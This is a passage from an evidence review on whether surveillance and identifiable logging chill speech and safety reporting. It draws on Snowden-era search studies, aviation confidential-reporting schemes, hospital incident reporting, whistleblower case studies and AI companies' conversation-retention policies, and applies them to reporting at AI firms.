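The courts decided the case on other grounds. The district court dismissed it in October 2015, holding that the plaintiffs had not sufficiently shown that the NSA was monitoring their communications. An appeals court later revived Wikimedia's claim, according to *Appeals Court Allows Wikimedia Challenge to NSA Internet Surveillance to Go Forward*, a statement from the ACLU, which represented the foundation. After the experts had filed their declarations, the district court ruled for the government on 16 December 2019, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*. It held that Wikimedia lacked standing, the kind of concrete injury required to sue, and that continuing the case would risk exposing state secrets.

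In September 2021 the appeals court disagreed with the district court about standing but still ended the case because of state secrets. Wikimedia Foundation's (2022) petition to the Supreme Court reprints that opinion. The main dispute over standing was whether the NSA must copy every message on a cable that it monitors. Page views are irrelevant to that question, which is about network engineering. The district court had also found no other injury that would give Wikimedia standing. In February 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

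The government's victory therefore does not establish that Salzberg was right about the statistics. Penney's study also had to show more in the lawsuit than it does for other uses. Salzberg objected that nothing in the data linked the drop to Upstream, since the leaks had exposed other American and British programmes at the same time. That gap is serious in a suit against Upstream, but it hardly matters to the question of whether publicity about surveillance changes behaviour.

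### How much the finding can support

There is good evidence that desktop views of these articles fell in mid-2013, and fairly good evidence that they fell by more than traffic to the site as a whole. Fear of surveillance is a plausible cause of the extra fall because it fits the date and a reasonable theory, but the small difference between sensitive and less sensitive articles counts against it. The claim of a lasting decline is weaker still.

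The study gives a modest reason to expect that some people will avoid lawful activity when they learn that someone may be watching, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. The 23% drop in views of the 47 articles partly reflects the fall in Wikipedia's total traffic and the surge of interest in April 2013. It also measures reading rather than reporting, so it doesn't support a prediction that logging would reduce an AI company's safety reports by nearly a quarter.

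The study's faults are not evidence that surveillance is harmless. Monthly page views are so noisy that a real loss of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed. A loss that small might not matter much among Wikipedia readers. But if the few people who stay silent include the only engineer who saw a failed safety test, the number of missing reports is a poor guide to the harm.

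## What do other studies say about people who know they are watched?

The Wikipedia study is the best known of several such studies. Other researchers have tracked Google searches, reminded people of surveillance before asking whether they would comment on a post, and interviewed journalists whose sources had become harder to reach. Commenting is closer to reporting wrongdoing than searching is, and talking to a journalist is closer still, but the measurements get rougher in the same order. None of these studies covered reports about AI products or reports by AI company staff, so applying their results to AI is again an inference.

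### Searching for sensitive words

For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Marthews and Tucker collected weekly Google Trends data on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners throughout 2013. Google Trends scores a term's popularity from 0 to 100 and doesn't publish the number of searches. The terms came from the Homeland Security list that Penney also used, Google's top 50 searches of the year, and embarrassing topics suggested by young people at a start-up centre in Massachusetts. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term from 1 to 5 on questions such as how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government.

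Their model was

search score = β·(sensitivity × after 6 June) + term + country + week + error

The "term" part accounts for some words always being more popular than others, and the "week" part accounts for anything that moves all searches at once, such as a holiday. β measures how much further searches for a term fell for each extra point on the sensitivity scale. The table gives β for trouble with the government.

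| Searches in | All of 2013 | Five weeks either side of the leaks | Same date in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 countries | −1.22* | −0.98* | −0.16 |
| United States | −2.23* | −2.00* | +0.07 |
| Other ten countries | −1.12* | −0.88 | −0.18 |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Raters gave "pipe bomb" a 4 and "agriculture" a 1.05, so by the model's estimate, the US score for "pipe bomb" fell by about 6.6 points more than the score for "agriculture". Outside the United States, people also cut back on searches that might cause trouble with a friend.

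This study withstands two objections that weakened the Wikipedia result. The 2012 column, a placebo test from a year before the leaks, shows no summer drop in sensitive searches. The US estimate hardly changes in the five-week comparison, which starts in early May, after the Boston Marathon bombing.

Another of the checks is much weaker evidence. Marthews and Tucker controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA, and β stayed the same to three decimal places. That was almost certain to happen, because story counts differed by country and week but not by search term, so they couldn't explain why some terms fell further than others.

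The size of the effect is uncertain. In a simpler version of the model, terms with above-average government ratings fell by about two points relative to the rest. Marthews and Tucker call this a fall of roughly 10%, although two points is nearer 16% of the average score of 13.3. In a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker used an earlier version of the analysis and put the fall in US searches at about 5%. The mean government rating was only 1.55, so even "antiviral", at 1.65, counted as a word that might get someone into trouble. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called press reports of the research a wild exaggeration and the change "small but definite", which still seems about right.

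Tucker had expected to find no effect, while Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, thought there might be one. Few people seem to have simply moved to a more private search engine, since DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Tracking by companies can have a similar effect. In March 2012 Google began combining each user's data across its services, which made searching less anonymous. Searches on sensitive subjects then fell by 3 to 7% relative to ordinary ones, with the largest drop in health topics. The decline lasted only a month or two.

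### Speaking when your view is unpopular

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, studied speech using the "spiral of silence" theory, which holds that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, making it seem even rarer and silencing others. Her 2016 experiment (described in Social Science Space, 2016) began with a survey of participants' political views. She then reminded a randomly chosen group that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Everyone saw a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq, and said how they thought other Americans felt about the strikes and whether they would voice their own opinion. The sample was either 224 or 255 people, depending on the published account.

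The effect depended on what participants thought of surveillance. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, supporters of surveillance spoke up more when they believed they were in the majority and less when they believed they were in the minority. People who merely tolerated it did the same, to a lesser extent. These two groups made up most of the sample.

Stoycheff's result fits Penney's conformity theory better than fear of the government alone, since a reminder of surveillance made the perceived majority view matter more. If fear were the whole explanation, one might expect the government's critics to be the most cautious. However, Stoycheff could not randomly assign people's attitudes to surveillance, and supporters may differ from opponents in other ways, such as how much they enjoy an argument. She also measured willingness to comment, not actual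 comments.

In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney compared government and company surveillance by asking American internet users to respond to hypothetical scenarios. Government surveillance and legal threats addressed to the respondent personally had the largest effects, ahead of company surveillance. This ranking may not apply to AI reporting, where the watcher is usually a company, because respondents were picturing a firm they could stop using, and an engineer can't leave her employer as easily.

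People report large changes after a real scandal. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), the introduction to Penney's book on chilling effects, cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users. 42% said the scandal had changed how they used Facebook. A quarter said they censored their posts, and 10% said they had deleted or deactivated their accounts. In the same survey, 82% said privacy concerns made them self-censor on social media. That figure is so high that it probably includes a lot of ordinary discretion.

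### Talking to a journalist

Human Rights Watch and the ACLU interviewed 92 people for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014). Half were journalists, most of whom had covered intelligence, national security or law enforcement. They said officials were much less willing to talk than a few years earlier, even about unclassified matters. One of them, Jonathan Landay, said sources now hesitated to explain the rationale for a foreign policy. Scott Shane of the *New York Times* said most reporting happens in a "huge gray area" between classified and unclassified information, and sources were increasingly unwilling to enter it.

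Talking to a journalist is the behavior in these studies that most resembles reporting wrongdoing. The source gives a particular person information that the source's employer may want to keep private, usually hoping it will lead to action. If someone traces the conversation, the source could lose her job or go to prison.

Both parts of r, the risk in the rule for deciding whether to report, had grown. Prosecutions of leakers had made punishment more likely, and bulk collection of phone records had made tracing easier. The journalist Peter Maass pointed out that a record of two people talking can support a prosecution even if the government doesn't know what they said.

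Precautions sometimes frightened sources away. Maass once urged a would-be source to send him information by post instead of electronically, and never heard from the person again. He suspects his advice made the danger obvious. Eric Schmitt of the *New York Times* worried that asking government sources to use encrypted email "brands them". He had some reason to worry, since prosecutors highlighted Thomas Drake's use of encrypted email when they charged him over suspected leaks about wasteful spending at the NSA. An elaborate secure channel for safety reports might also put people off if its precautions are their first sign that reporting is dangerous.

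Sources who kept talking sometimes said less. One national security reporter noticed that sources were more candid in person than over the phone, so the reporter spent more time near where they worked.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the people who receive disclosures. Journalists can describe a source who stopped calling, but they can only guess why, and they don't know about people who never called. The interviewers didn't compare the number of contacts before and after June 2013. They couldn't separate the effects of surveillance from those of the leak prosecutions or the new limits on officials' contact with the press. Both organisations were also campaigning for surveillance reform.

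Some of the journalists were less pessimistic. Barton Gellman said, "I don't feel like there's a drought, but there are more challenges", and thought he could do twice the work if he spent less effort on security. Steve Engelberg, the editor of ProPublica, agreed that the revelations had complicated national security reporting without shutting it down. The interviews are good evidence that disclosure became slower and harder, but weaker evidence about how much of it stopped.

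### Where the penalties are harsher

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The interviewees included opposition politicians, human rights defenders and journalists, all of whom had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Some feared prison, and one Zimbabwean described forced disappearance as "a reality for us".

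Many of them kept speaking but changed what they said. One Ugandan used to speak plainly on television, but the stations' owners were afraid too and asked for a milder tone, so "now I have to talk in parables". A Zimbabwean with a large public profile, whose fame gave some protection, estimated that a third of their tweets passed on information from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to share it themselves. Someone counting tweets would see only one outspoken person, not the frightened people who supplied the information.

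Surveillance also damaged trust between colleagues. Interviewees suspected friends and fellow activists of informing on them, and one said they had stopped organising large demonstrations and instead organised small ones among trusted friends. People who see something worrying at work often want to ask whether a colleague noticed it too. If they can't trust anyone enough to ask, they may never become confident enough to report it.

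Murray and colleagues chose people who had already had trouble with surveillance, so the interviews can't show how common these responses are. The interviews also can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of torture and detention. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) also reports on Zimbabwe. Murray and colleagues quote one of their interviewees saying the phrase in that title, so the two papers evidently share some material and the second is not independent confirmation.

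Murray and colleagues expect similar effects in other countries, though to different degrees. They cite research on anti-fracking protests in Britain, where local supporters stayed away because the police were filming. People facing milder risks probably respond in similar ways. An engineer who might lose her job could well speak in parables or pass her evidence to a better-protected colleague, but interviews with people who risk disappearance can't show how often she would.

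### The case against

The most detailed sceptical study, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015), tracked American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, using search records from Microsoft's Bing and data on page visits and privacy tools. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the first leaks. By comparison, the share searching for "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4% in the first week and then fell below their original level. Use of Tor, which hides people's location and browsing habits, rose by up to 10%, but only between the third and fifth weeks.

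These results are strong evidence against the idea that Snowden made ordinary Americans careful with their data. They are weaker evidence about chilling effects, because Preibusch measured interest in privacy and the use of protective tools, whereas Marthews and Tucker measured avoidance. Deciding not to search for "pipe bomb" takes less effort than installing and using Tor, so both studies could easily be right.

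A 2007 survey of Muslim Americans gives less support for a chilling effect. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reports that 70.7% thought the government was monitoring what Muslims did online, yet 89.1% said they had not changed their own online behaviour. Some may have been careful already, and people who think the government is watching may not confide in a pollster. Still, anyone who accepts surveys as evidence when people report a change should also accept this one.

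Suneal Bedi, a scholar of business law and ethics, makes a broader challenge in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (2021), which he discusses in ThinkND's *Not the (Speech) Chilling Effect We Think*. He disputes the common assumption that restricting some speech on online platforms makes people afraid to say things that are still allowed. His argument concerns rules about content, so even if he is right, people might still hold back when they know that someone is recording who said what.

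Judges have been sceptical too. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court treated the costs of avoiding possible surveillance as self-inflicted. Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* replies that the Snowden leaks let researchers measure effects that courts had assumed nobody could measure. That reply is fair for searching and reading, but less convincing for disclosure, where most of the evidence is still testimony.

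Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, report that people changed their searches in response to mass surveillance. They use this finding to answer another sceptical argument, that mass surveillance is too impersonal to frighten anyone. Their example is a driver who panics at the sight of a police car but ignores news of a programme that collects everybody's data. The car suggests an interest in that particular driver. A log that shows which employee opened a failed safety test is much more like the police car than the programme.

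Penney's book offers the most ambitious reply to the sceptics. He argues that conformity under threat is an evolved tendency, that it can work without people noticing, and that threats add up, so someone who faces surveillance, unclear rules and personal threats together will be more inhibited than someone who faces only one. The last claim is testable and would help explain why journalists' sources seem to have changed their behaviour more than people using Google. The claim about unconscious effects could explain why surveys miss a chilling effect, but believers could also use it to dismiss any survey that finds none. Conformity can lead to silence or to more extreme speech, depending on the group, so researchers need to say in advance which they expect.

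Penney also overstates his evidence when he writes that surveillance deterred "tens of millions of people, maybe more" from informing themselves, because the Wikipedia data are counts of page views, not people.

### Do the effects last, and who feels them?

How long the effects lasted depends on what researchers measured. Interest in privacy faded within weeks of the Snowden leaks, and the response to Google's 2012 policy lasted a month or two. The drop in sensitive searches lasted longer, and the estimated US drop was about the same for the rest of 2013 as for the first five weeks. None of these studies followed the same people for years. A single news story is also a poor model for a workplace, where people see daily reminders of monitoring and hear what happened to the last colleague who complained.

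Age makes some difference. Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, found that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes. Among those who had, 40% of people under 50 had changed at least one of the listed behaviours, compared with 27% of older people. Penney's 2017 survey also found larger effects among younger people, and among women. People whose work involves secrets or dissent seem to change most. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists journalists, lawyers, writers and American Muslims, although the 2007 survey casts some doubt on including the last group. Researchers have also looked for chilling effects in these groups more often than in other groups.

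People generally report larger changes in their behaviour than studies observe. A quarter of the Americans who had heard of the programmes told Rainie and Madden that they had changed how they used technology, and 28% of the writers who answered a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation, said they had censored themselves. Sensitive searches fell by only roughly 5 to 16%. Some of the gap is probably exaggeration, but the surveys also count people, while the search figures measure total volume. If a quarter of people cut their sensitive searches by a fifth and everyone else carried on as before, the total would fall by only 5%. Even this rough comparison is impossible for disclosures to journalists, because nobody has a count of the calls that sources decided not to make.

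## What happens to safety reports when the reporter can be identified and punished?

Aviation authorities count the safety reports they receive, and several have changed how they protect the people who send them. Their figures are a better comparison for AI safety reporting than page views or searches. But pilots and air traffic controllers often report their own mistakes, while an AI engineer may need to report a decision by her employer.

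### How NASA protects a pilot

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told pilots at other airlines.

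The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust an agency that could punish their members. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how the FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does research on aviation safety but has no power over pilots' licences.

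The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA currently handles safety reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the name still attached, which is why NASA tells people not to send such reports. For any other report, an analyst can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that might identify the people involved.

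The report is therefore confidential at first, because NASA knows who sent it, and anonymous once NASA returns the strip. Until then, analysts can call the reporter for more details. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a follow-up call and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters, so roughly one report in nine gained details that a fully anonymous system would have missed.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish her. But it might learn of the same mistake elsewhere, perhaps from a controller who saw her aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

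- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

A pilot is therefore safer reporting a mistake that someone else saw than staying silent. The expected loss r·L in the rule for deciding whether to report becomes a gain. An engineer who accuses her employer usually has no violation of her own to forgive, so a similar waiver would give her much less reason to report.

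Until 1979, the waiver was broader, and a single report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, complained that this had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders of the system replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters.

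Bond wanted to abolish the waiver but keep the reports anonymous. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would give details if the FAA could "build a case against him". The FAA still could not have used the reports, but many pilots distrusted it too much to notice the distinction. After Congress held hearings, Bond accepted a compromise that limited the waiver to the person who filed the report.

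Eisenbraun feared that some people would now stop reporting, but reports to the system grew from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*, now gives a figure of more than 10,000. This growth is poor evidence that pilots have become less afraid, because far more aircraft fly today, reporters can file online, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own systems.

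Two earlier changes are more informative, although the evidence for both is congressional testimony without yearly counts. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses in the air. When the agency revoked immunity after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it eventually abandoned the scheme. Reports to the later programme rose about tenfold when NASA took it over in 1976.

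The second change may have had more to do with who received reports than with immunity. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA had already decided to waive penalties in 1975, when it still received the reports itself, so changing the recipient could explain much of the difference in the number of reports. But the main aviation organisations also agreed to recommend the programme to their members, which might have increased reporting regardless of who received the reports.

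### Denmark's sixty-fivefold increase

Denmark first weakened the protection for reports and then strengthened it. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what reports contained. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, says that there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Danish accident investigators had also stopped giving the authority supplementary information, which might account for some of the fall.

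A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes how the law applies to air traffic controllers. A controller who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from punishment unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The report goes into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. They may give the controller's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the controller's competence. Breaching confidentiality and failing to report are both offences.

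The law also makes it risky to rely on other people's silence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if she reports it too.

Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) gives a total of 980 reports from controllers in the first year of a new reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. The next sentence counts only losses of separation, which occur when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. There were 40 to 50 of these reports in the first year, and again 15 the year before, so the apparent sixty-fivefold increase may come from comparing all reports with only one type.

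The 15 earlier reports therefore seem to have been entirely about losses of separation, while the 980 also covered equipment failures, departures from procedure and other events that controllers now had to report. Reports of losses of separation alone rose about threefold. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, supports this reading by describing the air traffic reports as covering a type of event that people had not previously reported. According to the paper, Denmark received 3,617 aviation reports in 2002, about 24% of them on air traffic control. That is roughly 870, reasonably close to 980 given that the two periods differ.

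Reports on flight operations, which pilots had already been filing under the old system, rose by more than 75%. Even this rise may partly be a recovery from an earlier fall. If these reports had halved after 1997, as the total did, and stayed at that level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them to only seven-eighths of the 1996 figure.

It's unclear from the threefold rise how much confidentiality or immunity contributed, because controllers also had a new legal duty to report, an electronic form, an extensive briefing campaign and a new department of investigators who told them what became of their reports. The authority was still receiving about 3,700 aviation reports a year in 2007, and a campaign alone probably wouldn't have kept the numbers up for that long. But the duty to report lasted as long as the protection did, so it could also explain why reporting stayed high.

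A rise in reports can also reflect a rise in incidents. In autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to nine in 2006. Christensen presents the figures as a gradual improvement. The early rise may well have come from better reporting, while the later fall could reflect safer flying, less diligent reporting or both.

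### The Dutch prosecution

On 10 December 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was starting to take off in poor visibility at Amsterdam Schiphol when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. They stopped in time. Two safety investigations found faults in the control tower's equipment and organisation. Buttons on a new panel were ambiguous, an assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, and the person coaching a trainee was also acting as supervisor.

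A prosecutor charged all three controllers with endangering people or property. In August 2001 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. An appeal court found all three guilty in September 2002 but imposed no punishment.

SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* says that controllers' incident reports fell by 50% during the proceedings. Moxon, writing for Flight International, attributes the same figure to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which blamed the prosecution for the fall. The head of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control provider, told him, "We are still suffering because of it." In a later account of its safety practices, LVNL (2024) says the fall came after the convictions in 2002.

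None of these accounts gives yearly counts, so readers can't check when the fall began or whether reports were already declining. The accounts probably all depend on LVNL's own records, which would make them one piece of evidence rather than three. The prosecution is still a plausible explanation for the fall, and a new form or a publicity campaign is an unlikely one.

If the prosecution was the cause, it frightened controllers even though no one was punished. This fits Schauer's point about the burden of defending oneself. The appeal court accepted that the case had deeply affected the controllers' lives. L in the rule for deciding whether to report should therefore include years under suspicion as well as any penalty.

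The Netherlands later stopped prosecuting unintentional, non-negligent violations that the authorities knew about only from a report. Prosecutors also need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation. LVNL says there have been no civil aviation prosecutions for more than ten years and that it now has an excellent reporting culture, but it doesn't say how far the number of reports recovered.

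The falls in reporting are in some ways better evidence than the rises. Reports fell after the FAA revoked immunity for near misses, after Denmark released the contents of reports, and after the Dutch prosecution. A new duty to report could also explain the Danish rise, but no such duty complicates the falls. The falls are still before-and-after counts without a comparison group, and people in aviation probably retell these cases because reporting changed. A country that weakened its protections and saw no change would have much less reason to publicise the result.

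### Recording without punishing

Report counts also leave out unreported incidents. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that there were probably more than ten of these for every incident a controller reported. This was an informed guess, since he had no independent count of incidents.

Airlines can count some incidents even if no pilot reports them. Under flight data monitoring, equipment on the aircraft records speed, height, engine settings and many other measurements on every flight. Software then checks for readings outside set limits, such as those from a hard landing or an approach that was too fast.

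In a typical programme, the analysts see the event but not the crew's names. Only a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen by the union, can match the flight to its crew and ask them what happened. Managers see the overall pattern and learn names only in circumstances the airline and its pilots agreed in advance. American rules also bar the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

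Recording and punishment can therefore be separated. In the earlier example, where an engineer's company logs who opens which test results, a gatekeeper could keep the log but stop managers from searching it for her name, and r need not rise if she trusted the arrangement. The aviation programmes don't show how many more people report voluntarily under such a system. Airlines still need voluntary reports, because a recorder may show that an aircraft descended too fast but not that the crew had misunderstood an instruction.

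*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled earlier research and found that monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and slightly more stressed, and performed no better. These outcomes don't include speaking up, so they give only indirect reason to expect fewer reports. A dissatisfied employee might report more problems or stop caring about them.

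In a field experiment for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a Chinese mobile phone factory where managers could see the whole production floor. Workers knew faster ways of doing their jobs but used the official methods when managers were near. Bernstein hung curtains around randomly chosen production lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15%. Because he chose the lines at random, we can be much more confident that the curtains caused the rise than we can be about what caused the changes in the aviation counts.

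The workers had been hiding useful improvements from people who could have spread them through the factory. However, hiding an improvement is different from hiding a danger, and Bernstein measured output rather than safety reports. The curtains also blocked the managers' view but left the ordinary production records in place, so the experiment is more about being watched by a boss than being logged by a computer.

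### Hospitals and company hotlines

Hospitals have to choose between named and anonymous incident forms. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on aviation reporting for the Dutch parliament, Hudson writes that a named report can expose its author to reprimand or prosecution. Anonymity protects the author, but makes malicious reports easier and usually prevents investigators from asking what happened. Hudson prefers confidential reporting, which, if run well, lets investigators ask questions without personal consequences for the reporter.

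Anonymity can also make reporting seem more futile, because the hospital can't easily tell an unknown reporter what it did about the problem. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed Australian doctors and nurses and found that lack of feedback was the most common barrier. An anonymous form might therefore lower r, the risk of punishment, but also a, the chance of changing something. If a hospital only replaces a named form with an anonymous one and counts the reports, it can't separate these effects from each other or from the effect of the attention that any new form attracts.

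Some staff don't report an incident because they don't recognise it as one. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's inspector general compared medical records with hospitals' incident reports and found that the reports covered only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Administrators said staff had not thought most of the missing events were reportable. Neither immunity nor anonymity would help in such cases. An AI tester might likewise see a model give a strange answer and not realise it was worth reporting.

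Expectations also affect which problems people report. Hudson describes Trommelen's 1990 study of a petrochemical company, which found that faulty hardware and design were more common in near-miss reports than among the causes of actual accidents, while conflicting goals and poor organisation were less common. He interpreted this to mean that staff reported problems they thought the company could fix and accepted the rest as facts of life. If he was right, a company could receive many reports about broken valves but few about the production targets that led people to ignore them.

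A low number of safety reports can also be a bad sign. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected drug errors in teams with better leadership, probably because nurses in those teams were more willing to discuss mistakes. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used data from a large provider of hotlines and other internal channels, and found that companies that received more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

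Acting on early reports may well prevent costly problems. But a well-managed company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the association doesn't prove that more reports lead to fewer lawsuits. It also doesn't measure fear, because employees who don't use a hotline may be frightened, may expect nothing to happen or may never have heard of it. It does suggest that managers shouldn't treat a low number of internal reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

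### Thirty people who spoke

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, using interviews and press reports to record what had encouraged or deterred the whistleblower.

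In many cases, he could not tell whether a particular deterrent had been present, so the paper gives ranges. Unclear cases all count as a no in the lower figure and as a yes in the higher one. The last column below excludes them.

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Possible range | Share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% | 72% |
| Distrust that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% | 71% |
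| Social disapproval | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% | 67% |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% | 29% |

Fear and futility appear about equally often. So many cases are unclear that the small differences among the first three rows mean little. The clear cases may also be unusual, since a whistleblower who felt afraid has more reason to mention it to an interviewer than one who didn't.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment or unjust dismissal. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside it. This is consistent with whistleblowers redirecting their reports because they distrusted the first recipient, although some may have gone outside because that recipient couldn't solve the problem.

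Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four gave information to journalists or to WikiLeaks, and two were later identified against their wishes. Beri and Baker warn against treating 13% as typical, because a named whistleblower makes a better news story and is more likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. They also suggest that distress may have kept some people from thinking clearly about anonymity. Retaliation may also be overrepresented on these lists, since a dismissal or a death threat can make a case famous.

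The larger problem is that everyone in the sample spoke. To know whether fear silences people, researchers would need to compare the reporting rates of frightened and unfrightened witnesses, but the dataset has no sample of witnesses who stayed silent. Suppose that 1,000 people see wrongdoing, and 900 of them fear retaliation. If 4% of the frightened people and 14% of the others report it, there will be 36 frightened whistleblowers and 14 unfrightened ones. Fear will appear in 72% of the reported cases, as it does in the table, even though it cut the reporting rate by more than two-thirds.

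But the figure would also be 72% if fear had no effect on reporting and 72% of all witnesses were afraid, so we can't tell from it whether protection from retaliation would lead to more reports. Beri and Baker think it could, and they also recommend anonymous tips, financial rewards and enough staff to process the reports. Their cases make these proposals reasonable, but don't test whether they would work.

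They did look for information about colleagues who had known of the wrongdoing and not reported it. What they found was too sparse and imprecise to publish as separate data, but it informed their judgements about what had motivated the whistleblowers.

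## Do AI users and outside testers hold back when their activity is logged?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether logging reduces chatbot users' reports of AI harms. Users can usually report a harmful answer by pressing a thumbs-down button. The company that receives the report already has the conversation and often knows who was typing. Researchers have studied what people are willing to tell a chatbot, mostly through interviews. Some people leave things out and many confide a great deal, but neither habit is good evidence of whether they would report a harmful answer.

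### What the companies keep, and who reads it

Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers personal ChatGPT accounts, the company collects a user's name, contact details, IP address, prompts and uploaded files. It also records when someone submits feedback on an answer. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days, unless it needs to keep them longer for safety, security or legal reasons.

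OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens conversations for signs of rule-breaking, using blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Trained staff then read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation, and can ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a date.

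Google's reviewers also read some ordinary chats to judge the quality of the answers. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Users can stop quality reviews of their future chats by switching off the Keep Activity setting, but people may still read those chats for safety reasons. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the safety scores its software gave them for up to seven years.

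Conversations can also reach the authorities. OpenAI (2026) promises in its policy for government agencies to answer their requests only under valid legal process or in a life-threatening emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. But the company's privacy policy also permits disclosure without a request if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law.

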